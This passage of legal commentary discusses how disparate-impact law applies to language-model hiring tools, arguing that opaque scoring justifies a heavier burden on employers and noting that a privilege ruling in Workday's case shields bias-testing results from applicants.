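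A low ratio opens an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation, and the employer can still justify the practice, which answers much of this objection. But a language model is harder to justify than a typing test, because the employer may not know which part of a résumé lowered the score. The law therefore places a heavier burden on employers that use opaque tools. That seems fair, since the alternative is to make rejected applicants explain a system they have never seen.

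Liability can also discourage companies from testing their tools, because a bad result could help a plaintiff. The privilege ruling in Workday's case reduces that risk for companies that test through their lawyers, but it keeps the results from applicants who would need them to prove their claims.
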